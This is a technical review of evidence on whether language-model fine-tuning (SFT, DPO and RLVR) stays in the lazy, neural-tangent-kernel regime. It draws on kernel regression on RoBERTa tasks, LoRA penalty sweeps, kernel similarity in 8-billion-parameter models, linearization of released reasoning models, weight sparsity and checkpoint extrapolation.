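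To test whether a fine-tuning run is lazy, a researcher could keep the pretrained output, multiply only the change in output by α, and divide the learning rate by α². Under plain gradient descent, a run that is already lazy should follow the same curve at any larger α. If the plateau lengthens or the rise disappears, the rise depended on feature learning.

| Observation | Under a fixed kernel | Under feature learning | Value as evidence |
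|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training loss falls more and more slowly | Always, with small gradient steps | Common from a pretrained start | Weak |
| Supervised training loss stalls, then speeds up at a constant learning rate | Impossible with small gradient steps | Expected from a small start | Strong, against laziness |
| Performance on new examples improves late | Possible | Possible | None alone |
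| Reward stalls, then rises suddenly | Expected from a low success rate | Possible | None alone |
| Accuracy jumps while log-probabilities change smoothly | Possible | Possible | None |
| The linearized model reproduces the outputs before and after a rise | Yes | Not if new features caused the rise | Strong |
| Logits speed up by more than the training signal does | No | Yes, if the kernel grows | Strong, against laziness |
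| A larger output scale changes the shape of the curve | No | Yes | Strong, against laziness |

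## Controlled experiments on small-data fine-tuning

Computing a tangent kernel takes a gradient for every output on every example, so the most direct tests of laziness use small models, short outputs and few training examples. These tests show that the pretrained model's gradients are often enough to learn a simple task. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves those gradients unchanged is weaker and varies from task to task.

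### Fourteen tasks with RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues ran the first systematic test on a language model. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks. Eight tasks involve classifying single sentences, such as film reviews by sentiment or questions by type, and six involve classifying pairs of sentences. For each task they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64, so each set for a two-class task had only 32 or 128 examples. They chose the learning rate, batch size and checkpoint using a validation set of the same size.

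"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" counts a task as solved by the eNTK if kernel regression reaches at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned score. It reports that the eNTK consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that eight of these also showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. The eight are four sentiment tasks (SST-2, SST-5, MR and CR), a test of whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), two paraphrase tasks (MRPC and QQP) and one entailment task (RTE).

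The table gives average accuracy with 16 examples per class and plain gradient descent. The last two columns, calculated from the scores, show the kernel's result as a share of the fine-tuned score and of the improvement from fine-tuning.

| Task | Pretrained | Kernel regression | Fine-tuned | Share of score | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 100% | 99% |
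| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 99% | 93% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question) | 51.2 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 97% | 82% |
| MPQA (polarity of short phrases) | 68.2 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 92% | 54% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 90% | 44% |
| TREC (type of question) | 27.4 | 56.0 | 80.3 | 70% | 54% |

The 90 percent criterion is easy to meet when the pretrained model already performs well. On CR, the pretrained model would meet it without any training. MPQA passes even though the kernel achieves only about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The count of 12 also depends on narrow margins, since MNLI just misses the cutoff with an average of 53.0, or 89.5 percent of the fine-tuned score.

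Since a lazy run has to match kernel regression, the 24-point gap on TREC is good evidence that fine-tuning did something that regression on the starting gradients could not. But a poor kernel score can also come from the regression method. For Adam, the theoretically correct kernel scored only 22.7 on TREC, below the pretrained model, while a symmetric approximation scored 58.1. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the solver for asymmetric kernels sometimes performs badly.

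### How much change the thresholds allow

Malladi and colleagues used thresholds they set by hand to decide whether fine-tuning itself was lazy. Post-hoc linearization had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's average relative change had to be below 2.

A model can meet both thresholds and still do a lot of feature learning. For example, the two-weight adapter from the theory of LoRA would meet both with a target of 1.4 times a₀², although it is clearly outside the lazy regime. Gradient descent makes its kernel 2.97 times as large (a relative change of 1.97), and the linearized model still reproduces 71 percent of the change in output.

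Measuring accuracy makes the linearization test even easier to pass, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Suppose fine-tuning moves the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible" from −1 to 4, and the linearized model moves it only to 0.5. The linearized model reproduces 30 percent of the change but gives the same answer, so it counts as fully correct.

With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the average relative change in the kernel was 0.37 on MR, 0.66 on SST-2 and CR, 0.97 on SST-5, and 1.04 on Subj. All five are among the eight tasks that showed kernel behaviour, but of these five, only MR would meet a stricter threshold of 0.5. MPQA, with a change of 0.44, would also meet it, but linearization fails on that task.

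Some of the linearization results don't depend on where the threshold is set. On SST-2, again with 64 examples per class but now with Adam, accuracy rose from 79.0 percent before training to 88.6 in the linearized model and 89.3 in the fine-tuned network, which is close to what a lazy run should produce. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1 to 56.8 percent, but the same weights in the linearized model gave 43.6, which is lower than before training, so no reasonable threshold would class this run as lazy.

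### AG News and the choice of learning rate

AG News, the news-topic task, is the clearest case in which the kernel is sufficient for the task but fine-tuning with Adam does not stay in the kernel regime. The pattern was the same with 16 and 64 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues attribute the departure from the kernel regime to the learning rate, which they had chosen for accuracy.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by rerunning the task at a lower learning rate. A higher rate could take a run out of the lazy regime in two ways. It moves the weights further in the same number of steps, so the run may just go further along the path that a slower run would also follow. Alternatively, large steps may put training on a different path, for instance because it becomes unstable in directions of high curvature. To separate the two, one could train at a much lower rate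 until the loss matches that of the original run, then linearize both. If the slow run has also left the lazy regime by then, the distance matters more than the step size.

Kernel regression can be a useful substitute for fine-tuning even if fine-tuning is not lazy. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) scores each training example by its average effect on test accuracy when added to subsets of the other examples. Doing this exactly would mean fine-tuning a model on every possible subset. The paper instead uses eNTK regression, which needs the kernel matrix to be computed only once because the matrix for any subset is part of the full one. This substitution requires the same examples to be helpful under both methods, which similar overall accuracy does not guarantee.

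### A penalty sweep with LoRA

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to control laziness directly by varying the strength λ of their penalty on distance from the starting weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA for up to ten passes over the data. Unlike their theorems, the experiments used cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer. The table shows results for SST-2 and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatically acceptable. "Distance" is how far the weights moved, and "gap" is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models at one point in training.

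| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
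| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The distance fell steadily as the penalty grew, but the gap did not. On SST-2, a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) reduced the distance by more than a third but increased the gap by about a fifth, and the gap fell below its unpenalized value only once λ reached 5. On CoLA, the gap rose and fell before declining at the strongest penalties. Accuracy changed little up to λ = 10 and dropped at λ = 50.

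The gap is also surprisingly large at short distances. If it came only from the network's curvature, it should shrink roughly with the square of the distance. Between λ = 0 and λ = 50 on SST-2, the distance fell by a factor of 8.6, so the gap should have fallen by a factor of about 74, but it fell by a factor of only 1.6.

Part of the reason may be that the linearized model in the paper's theory has its own weights and trains without the penalty, unlike in post-hoc linearization. A strong penalty can then limit how far the network moves while the linearized model keeps moving, which creates a gap even if the network has no curvature. The pretrained model's outputs would help, because a gap of 1.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how much training changed the outputs in total. The sweep shows that a moderate penalty can keep the weights close to the start with little loss of accuracy,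 but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting run is lazy.

In an appendix, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimate how smooth the network is near its pretrained weights. The largest sensitivity they measured rose by less than 2 percent over the distance tested. But they measured the output's sensitivity to changes in the *input*, and their theorems require its sensitivity to changes in the *weights*, so the estimate doesn't supply the missing constants.

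Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to forecast performance from the kernel, with mixed results. They used 32 training examples to compute the condition number of the starting kernel, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For a fixed choice of layers, tasks with a higher condition number generally had lower accuracy after training. Within a single task, the measure was less useful. On the film-review dataset IMDb, two choices of attention matrices to train had condition numbers of 9.6 and 5,899 but final accuracies of 89.49 and 89.50 percent. They suggest that comparing different sets of trained matrices would require adjusting for model complexity. The pattern across tasks could also arise simply because some tasks are harder.

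### Kernel similarity in models with 8 billion parameters

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the kernel in models much larger than RoBERTa-base, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (a separate paper from the RLVR study by Wang, Liu and colleagues). They wanted to find general training data that would help with a specialized task. Their method, NTK-Selector, ranks candidate examples by their average kernel similarity to 1,000 examples from the target domain, which only makes sense if the starting kernel remains informative during training.

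They therefore computed the kernel matrix before and during fine-tuning and took the cosine similarity of the two matrices:

S = ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A similarity S of 1 means that one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. During LoRA training on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, S was above 0.99 at most checkpoints over ten passes through the data. But on the financial task, Llama averaged 0.979 after the first pass, with a large spread between runs, before returning to 0.999. Qwen averaged 0.979 on the medical task after the tenth pass.

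Full fine-tuning moved the kernel further than LoRA did. In all four models compared on the financial task, the similarity after ten passes was lower under full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.985 with full fine-tuning and 0.998 with LoRA, and for Hermes3-8B it was 0.988 and 0.992.

The measure ignores the kernel's overall size, and Wang and colleagues prove a theorem to justify this. They split the current kernel into a multiple of the starting kernel and a remainder:

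Kₜ = aₜK₀ + Rₜ.

Suppose first that the remainder is zero and that gradient descent takes very small steps. The outputs then change in the same direction as they would under K₀, but aₜ times as fast. Training therefore follows the same path as it would with a fixed kernel, only at a different speed. If aₜ is 2, for example, it moves along that path twice as fast. A kernel that changes only in size thus breaks the strict definition of laziness, but the starting kernel still predicts the path that training takes.

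When the remainder is not zero, it adds a perturbation to the rate of change. If the similarity is at least 1 − ε, the theorem bounds the perturbation, as a fraction of the size of K₀ times the size of the error signal, by

√(2ε) / (1 − ε).

For a similarity of 0.99, ε is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.14, so even a nearly perfect similarity permits a perturbation of 14 percent. The exact expression in the proof, √(1 − S²)/S, gives 4.5 percent for a similarity of 0.999, 17 percent for 0.985 (full fine-tuning in Qwen), and 21 percent for 0.979. The bound applies at each moment, so small deviations can also add up over a long training run.

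### What a cosine of 0.99 can miss

Fourteen percent of the kernel's overall size can be much larger than the part that matters for the task. The similarity is *uncentred*, so it includes whatever all the inputs have in common. If their gradients share a large component, it dominates the cosine and hides changes in how the kernel distinguishes between inputs.

In an example with 100 inputs in two classes of 50, each input starts with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with every other input, so the kernel doesn't distinguish the classes. After training, the value is 1 for two inputs in the same class and 0.8 for two inputs in different classes. The kernel matrices before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.994. But the eigenvalue for the pattern that separates the classes has grown from 0.1 to 10, so training with the new kernel would learn the distinction a hundred times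 as fast. Centring both matrices before comparing them subtracts the shared component and lowers the similarity to 0.10.

The theorem still holds in this example. It allows a perturbation of about 11 percent of the kernel's overall size, which is 90, so the allowance of about 10 covers the entire change from 0.1 to 10. The example doesn't establish that real language models behave this way, but a large shared component is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a few dimensions with very large variance dominate the hidden activations of language models. Centred similarities would show how much of the stability comes from such a component, and the similarity between the kernels of two unrelated models would be a useful baseline.

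Combining the outputs can also hide changes. A language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the standard kernel in this paper adds up the contributions of all of them. A classification task depends on the few tokens that express the answer, so the kernel for those tokens could change a lot while the total barely changes. Malladi and colleagues computed their kernels only for the label words. For data selection, NTK-Selector uses an approximation that takes less computation, based on the gradient of the sum of all the scores. That sum is an odd quantity to track, because adding the same amount to every score changes it without changing the predicted probabilities. Even so, the approximation's rankings of input pairs had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the standard kernel's.

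Wang and colleagues also ran kernel regression, which reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in each of three domains. This result is less impressive when compared with the untrained Llama model's scores.

| Domain | Before training | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial (average of three tasks) | 72.5 | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| Legal (average of two tasks) | 58.9 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
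| Psychological (one task) | 78.8 | 85.1 | 88.4 |

Kernel regression beat the model before fine-tuning only in the psychological domain. In the legal domain, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples made the model worse, so matching the fine-tuned model there doesn't show that kernel regression can reproduce the gains from fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the model's generated answers included a chain of reasoning, while the regression only had to choose a class. Still, these results don't add much to the case for lazy training.

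Selecting data with NTK-Selector improved Llama's average score over eight tasks. The score was 76.6 percent after training on 1,000 domain examples and 9,000 selected ones, compared with 74.3 percent when the 9,000 were random and 68.7 percent with the domain examples alone. The starting kernel evidently contains useful information about which examples resemble one another. This result is compatible with lazy training, but it would also be compatible with a kernel that changed considerably, as long as the early gradients remained a reasonable guide.

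### Relative influence in SFT and preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, rely on a still weaker form of stability. They study how a training step on one example changes the model's log-probabilities on another. For a small step, the change is a product of three factors: a term for the current predictions on the second example, the eNTK between the two examples, and the error signal on the first. The same calculation leads to the lazy regime, but here it covers only a single step, so the kernel does not have to stay fixed.

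To describe a whole training run, they assume that the *relative* influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. If learning example A affects B more than C early in training, it should continue to do so. They consider a constant kernel too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models. They checked the weaker assumption directly in a small network for handwritten digits. In language models, where calculating the full kernel takes too much computation, they estimated it indirectly from observed changes in predictions. A stable order of influence leaves a lot of room for feature learning, because every kernel value could change by a different factor without altering the order.

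Ren and Sutherland's analysis nevertheless helps show what requires feature learning, because some surprising effects of preference training do not. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response. If three possible responses have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the kernel treats their scores as independent, a step of size 1 that pushes down the third changes the probabilities to 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 percent. The second response loses half its probability although the step did not target it, and the most likely response gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and occurs even if the kernel never changes. A developer who saw the second response disappear could easily mistake this for a change in the model's representations.

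### When leaving the regime improves the result

The CLIP experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are evidence that a linearized model cannot always match ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of regime can affect performance. Even when they trained the linearized model directly, it performed somewhat worse, which means ordinary fine-tuning gained something by leaving the tangent space.

The RoBERTa results extend this to language, at least for kernel regression. On MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, fine-tuning with 512 examples per class had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.2, compared with 80.7 for kernel regression. The extra flexibility can also hurt when data are scarce. On MR with 16 examples per class, networks fine-tuned with Adam averaged 81.3 percent, while the same weights in the linearized model averaged 84.3. Malladi and colleagues note that kernel regression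 can give less weight to anomalous examples, which sometimes lets it outperform fine-tuning on small datasets.

### Data size, prompt, learning rate and task fit

With more data, the starting kernel generally matches fine-tuning less well, although not on every task. The next table shows by how many points fine-tuning with plain gradient descent outscored kernel regression in experiments by Malladi and colleagues.

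| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MRPC | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| QNLI | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| MNLI | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| TREC | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

On SST-2, there was almost no gap between the kernel and the fine-tuned network, even with 512 examples per class. On TREC, the gap shrank as the kernel's performance approached that of the network, which was already close to perfect. Kernel drift mostly increased with data. Between 16 and 64 examples per class, the average relative change in the kernel rose from 0.39 to 0.66 on SST-2, from 0.14 to 0.37 on MR, and from 0.60 to 1.04 on Subj.

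These comparisons do not isolate the amount of data, because the length of training grew with it. Training was capped at 32 steps per example, so the limit for a two-class task was about 1,000 steps at the smallest size and about 33,000 at the largest. A longer run has more time to leave the lazy regime, whatever the number of examples. The learning rate and batch size were also tuned separately for each training set, using the validation set.

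Varying the prompt comes closest to a clean comparison. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, Malladi and colleagues replaced the phrase "It was" and a blank with the blank alone. Fine-tuning accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 88.1 percent, while kernel regression fell from 88.3 to 78.3. On MR, kernel regression fell from 84.7 to 78.7. With the bare blank, fine-tuning therefore found a solution that kernel regression on the starting gradients could not. Using a new classifier head instead of the prompt had a similar effect. With 64 examples per class, the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression on SST-2 was 0.5 points with the prompt and 7.9 with a head. The effect was much weaker outside the sentiment tasks, and on QQP the gap stayed practically zero with the bare blank. Malladi and colleagues report only accuracies for the alternative prompts, so the prompt's effect on kernel drift and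 post-hoc linearization is unknown.

The learning rate is the only one of the four factors that a study has varied while holding the other settings fixed and tracking the kernel. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on the financial task for 50 passes at rates of 0.0002 and 0.002. The final kernel similarities were 0.999 and 0.998, and training diverged at 0.02. This suggests that the kernel is stable at rates below those that make training diverge, but the test covers a single task and used the uncentred cosine, which might not register the changes that matter. The AG News result suggests a greater role for the learning rate, although that experiment did not vary it. Post-hoc linearization of the same task at several rates would be more informative than either result.

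Task fit is the hardest to assess. The theory of natural tasks predicts lazy training when the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, and Malladi and colleagues attribute the kernel's failures to prompts that don't do this well. The prompt for TREC adds only a colon, many MPQA examples are a word or two long and don't fit a prompt meant for whole sentences, and placing "Maybe" between two sentences in MNLI is ungrammatical. These explanations came after the results, and the entailment tasks don't fit them well. The pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI, where the kernel failed, but hardly better than chance on RTE, where the kernel worked.

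None of these studies varied task fit alone. Their tasks also differ in subject, number of classes, text length and prompt. A cleaner experiment would keep the texts and training schedule the same and change only the label words, for example from "great" and "terrible" to two arbitrary nouns. The task would require the same information, but the pretrained model would no longer start out close to solving it. If post-hoc linearization then failed where it had succeeded before, task fit would be the cause.

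## Measurements on released models after large-scale post-training

Developers often publish a model's weights both before and after a stage of post-training, so researchers can compare the two without repeating the training. They can therefore test for laziness in models with billions of parameters, after far more training than in the small-data experiments. But developers did not design these runs as a controlled comparison, so an SFT model and an RLVR model usually differ in data, learning rate and length of training as well as in their objective.

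### Linearized versions of six released models

Nguyen and colleagues applied post-hoc linearization to two SFT models and four RLVR models, and measured the error as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearized models' predictions. Three of the RLVR models were trained with GRPO and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Training | Divergence |
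|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 17.95 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.060 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 0.052 |

The smaller SFT value is about a hundred times the largest RLVR value. Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 152,000, or about 11.9. Both SFT values are larger than this, so the linearized SFT models predict worse than a uniform guess, and almost certainly worse than the models from which training started. This is strong evidence that the two SFT runs left the lazy regime, but it doesn't show how far they went.

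### The missing baseline

The small RLVR values are harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues do not report how far each fine-tuned model moved from its starting model. If the divergence between Polaris-4B and its starting model were 0.5, the linearized model's divergence of 0.052 from Polaris-4B would mean that it accounts for about 90 percent of the change. If Polaris-4B had moved only 0.052, the linearized model would approximate it no better than the starting model does.

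The second possibility is realistic, because RLVR changes few predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR on answers written by the trained model, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence with a maximum of ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of token positions after DAPO, and at more than 98 percent after a GRPO run known as SimpleRL. Yet DAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 8 to 44 percent.

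The average divergence over tokens can therefore be small even if training has greatly changed a model's performance. If two models agree exactly at 90 percent of positions and have a KL divergence of 0.5 at the rest, their average divergence is 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues found about that value for three of their four linearized RLVR models. The Qwen team used different models and a different measure, so this doesn't supply the missing baseline, but it makes a low baseline plausible.

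An average also gives little weight to the tokens that matter most. The Qwen team let the untrained model write answers and substituted tokens from the trained model only where the two models' predictions diverged. Replacing about 4 percent of the tokens was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and about 8 percent to match DAPO's. So a linearized model could have a very low average error and still miss the changes that raised accuracy.

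Nguyen and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of individual tokens under the fine-tuned and linearized models correlated closely for RLVR but hardly at all for SFT. Again, the starting model's log-probabilities might correlate just as closely with the fine-tuned model's. Correlating the *changes* in log-probability would avoid this problem. Another test would be to have the linearized model answer the benchmark questions itself and measure how much of the improvement in accuracy it reproduces.

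### Drift in activations, kernels and weights

To test whether representations had changed, Nguyen and colleagues compared hidden activations before and after training. The main directions of variation rotated much less in the RLVR models than in the SFT models, and the strength of variation along them also changed less. These measurements do not depend on a linearized model, so they are independent evidence for the contrast between SFT and RLVR. No known threshold on them separates lazy training from feature learning, so they can only be used to compare the runs.

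They also computed the eNTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples, using only the weights in its MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately). The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered near zero after RLVR but were spread much more widely after SFT. This is the most direct evidence in the study that RLVR leaves the kernel nearly fixed. But it covers only one model, and a large component shared by all inputs could hide important changes, as in the NTK-Selector study.

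In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined which features changed. They trained one sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, on activations from both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its GRPO checkpoints, so every checkpoint had the same dictionary of features. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change was over four times as great in layer 27 as in layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

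Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Much of the gain from this short run therefore came from better formatting, which a model could plausibly learn using the features it already has. That fits the lazy description, although a small change in the activations does not guarantee a small change in the gradients.

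In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in the weights: RLVR barely rotated the leading singular directions of the weight matrices or changed their singular values, while SFT changed both considerably. They argue that each RLVR step makes only a small change to the output probabilities, and that the pretrained network steers this change into directions of low curvature.

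Even if this is correct, it does not imply that training is lazy. Curvature in their theory mostly reflects how strongly a weight change affects the output probabilities, whereas laziness depends on how much the gradient changes during training. A direction with little effect on the output could even make training less lazy, because the weights must move further along it. Their bound also covers only a single step, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change.

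### Data, learning rate and starting point

Some of the contrast between SFT and RLVR may come from how developers use them. The least confounded pair in the linearization table is Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, with a divergence of 17.95, and GT-Qwen3-8B-Base, with 0.042. Both start from Qwen3-8B-Base, so a difference in starting model cannot explain the gap. But the SFT data included code as well as mathematics, and the published comparison does not match learning rates or run lengths.

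The learning rate may explain the difference between RL and SFT. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), RL typically uses smaller learning rates than SFT because large changes destabilize it. Its GRPO runs became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005. Earlier work also showed that SFT disturbs a model's features less at a low learning rate than at a high one.

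Zhu and colleagues compared a better-matched pair of models, both trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to a similar level in mathematics, one with SFT and the other with RL. The SFT model still showed larger rotations and larger changes in its singular values. Models can therefore reach similar performance with different amounts of weight change, although this comparison doesn't control for the learning rate or the training data either.

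The origin of the training text may matter more than the objective. RLVR trains a model on its own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, while SFT often trains it on text from people or other models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of origin and objective in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* by counting how many weights stayed effectively unchanged.

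| Method | Source of the training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Unfamiliar to the model | 6.8% |
| SFT | The model's own answers, filtered by rejection sampling | 91.2% |
| SFT, repeated with fresh answers | The model's own answers, filtered by rejection sampling | 69.4% |
| DPO | Unfamiliar to the model | About 7% |
| DPO | Familiar from earlier SFT | 81.4% |

SFT on familiar text resembles reinforcement learning on this measure, and DPO on unfamiliar text resembles ordinary SFT. The rows come from different models, so this is not a controlled experiment either. For a controlled test, a researcher could train copies of the same model with RLVR, with SFT on its own correct answers, and with SFT on another model's answers, all at the same learning rate, and linearize each. If only the copy trained on another model's answers left the lazy regime, the unfamiliar text would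 be the cause.

### Sparse updates and 16-bit storage

Mukherjee and colleagues found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of weights stayed effectively unchanged across ten models trained with RL or preference methods. In their SFT models, only about 6 to 15 percent of weights stayed unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues see lazy training as a possible explanation for such sparse updates.

Their table appears to contain a copying error, however. It lists 69.5 percent of the weights in Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT as unchanged, which would break the pattern for SFT models. Zhu and colleagues report 0.6 percent for that model and 69.5 percent for the GRPO run that followed it, and their figures for the other five models are identical to those in the table. With the correction, nearly all the weights changed in both SFT models, while between 45.5 and 79.9 percent stayed unchanged in the four RLVR models.

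This sparsity depends heavily on the number format used to store the weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Adam would need roughly 60 steps in the same direction to move it that far at a learning rate of 0.000001, or roughly six at 0.00001.

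*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured this effect in a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion parameters. One update changed more than 99 percent of the weights in the optimizer's more precise 32-bit copy, but only about 0.6 percent differed after conversion to bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that rounding explains only part of the sparsity, because the sets of weights changed in five RLVR runs from the same starting model overlapped more than chance would predict.

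Laziness does not depend on how many weights change, so sparsity is a poor test for it. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, although the updates were sparse, the average update matrix had more than 99 percent of its maximum possible rank, so RL was not making the kind of low-rank change that LoRA imposes.

### How straight the paths are

Wang and colleagues measured linearity over time in 12 RLVR runs and, for comparison, one SFT run. The RLVR runs cover models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three algorithms, and tasks in mathematics and instruction following. Across these runs, the median R² of a straight-line fit over time ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for individual weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

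The SFT run had a median of 0.43, but it was not closely comparable to the other runs. According to the paper's text, it used the same base model as the main RLVR run, but the table of settings lists Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on school mathematics problems. The SFT learning rate was 0.001, a thousand times the usual RLVR rate and a hundred times the highest one tested.

A random walk gives these values a useful baseline. If a weight moved up or down at random at every step, a straight line fitted to its path would have an average R² of about 0.44, however long the walk. The SFT weights were about as straight as that, while the RLVR weights were much straighter. RLVR therefore does seem to involve a real drift in a consistent direction. (The analysis leaves out weights that never changed.)

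Besides small updates, Wang and colleagues rule out two other explanations for the straight paths. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent left the median at 0.81, so the optimizer's smoothing does not explain them. Earlier SFT does not explain them either, because a run that started directly from the Qwen3-8B base model had the highest median.

Their preferred explanation is that RLVR's training signal is noisy, because it gives every token in an answer the same credit and so rewards some bad steps and punishes some good ones. They argue that these errors average out over many steps, leaving only the most common successful patterns to drive training. To test this, they added noise to SFT by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, and a similar method that worked on whole sequences raised it to 0.57. Adding more noise eventually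 lowered R² again.

The result supports their explanation only in part. Even with added noise, SFT's path remained less straight than that of any RLVR run. Reversing signs also weakens the average training signal (reversing a quarter of them halves it), so training is slower and covers less of a curved path, and a shorter piece of a curve looks straighter. In the earlier example with f = w, halving the learning rate raises the R² over the first 30 steps from about 0.86 to 0.96 without any noise. A better control would compare the noisy and ordinary runs at the same training loss.

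Wang and colleagues also prove that, if training is lazy, the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training. They justify the assumption of lazy training with the RoBERTa experiments of Malladi and colleagues, although only some of those tasks showed kernel behaviour. The gradient's size can still change, because the theorem multiplies the fixed direction by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This factor grows from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

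One of their other measurements is closer to a test for laziness. If a layer's weights change by ΔW and its input changes by Δx, its output changes by

ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx.

The linearized model omits the last term, as in the three-layer example from the theory of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that this term was very small in a representative layer. Most of the change came from W Δx, which accumulates from the earlier layers. Lazy training should produce this pattern, but the measurement covers only one layer, and Δx can contain non-linear effects from all the layers before it.

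### Predicting later checkpoints

If the weights move along straight lines, later checkpoints should be predictable from early ones. Wang and colleagues extended the line between two checkpoints and found that moderate extrapolation improved accuracy on AIME 2024. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked at a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. Alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps worked better, reaching 38 percent accuracy after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

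*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* refines this method. For each weight matrix, it finds the single direction that best describes the changes over the first checkpoints, fits a straight line to the movement along it, and discards the rest. Using the first 15 to 20 percent of a 500-step run, the method nearly matched or slightly exceeded full training's final accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Full RLVR | Extrapolated |
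|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
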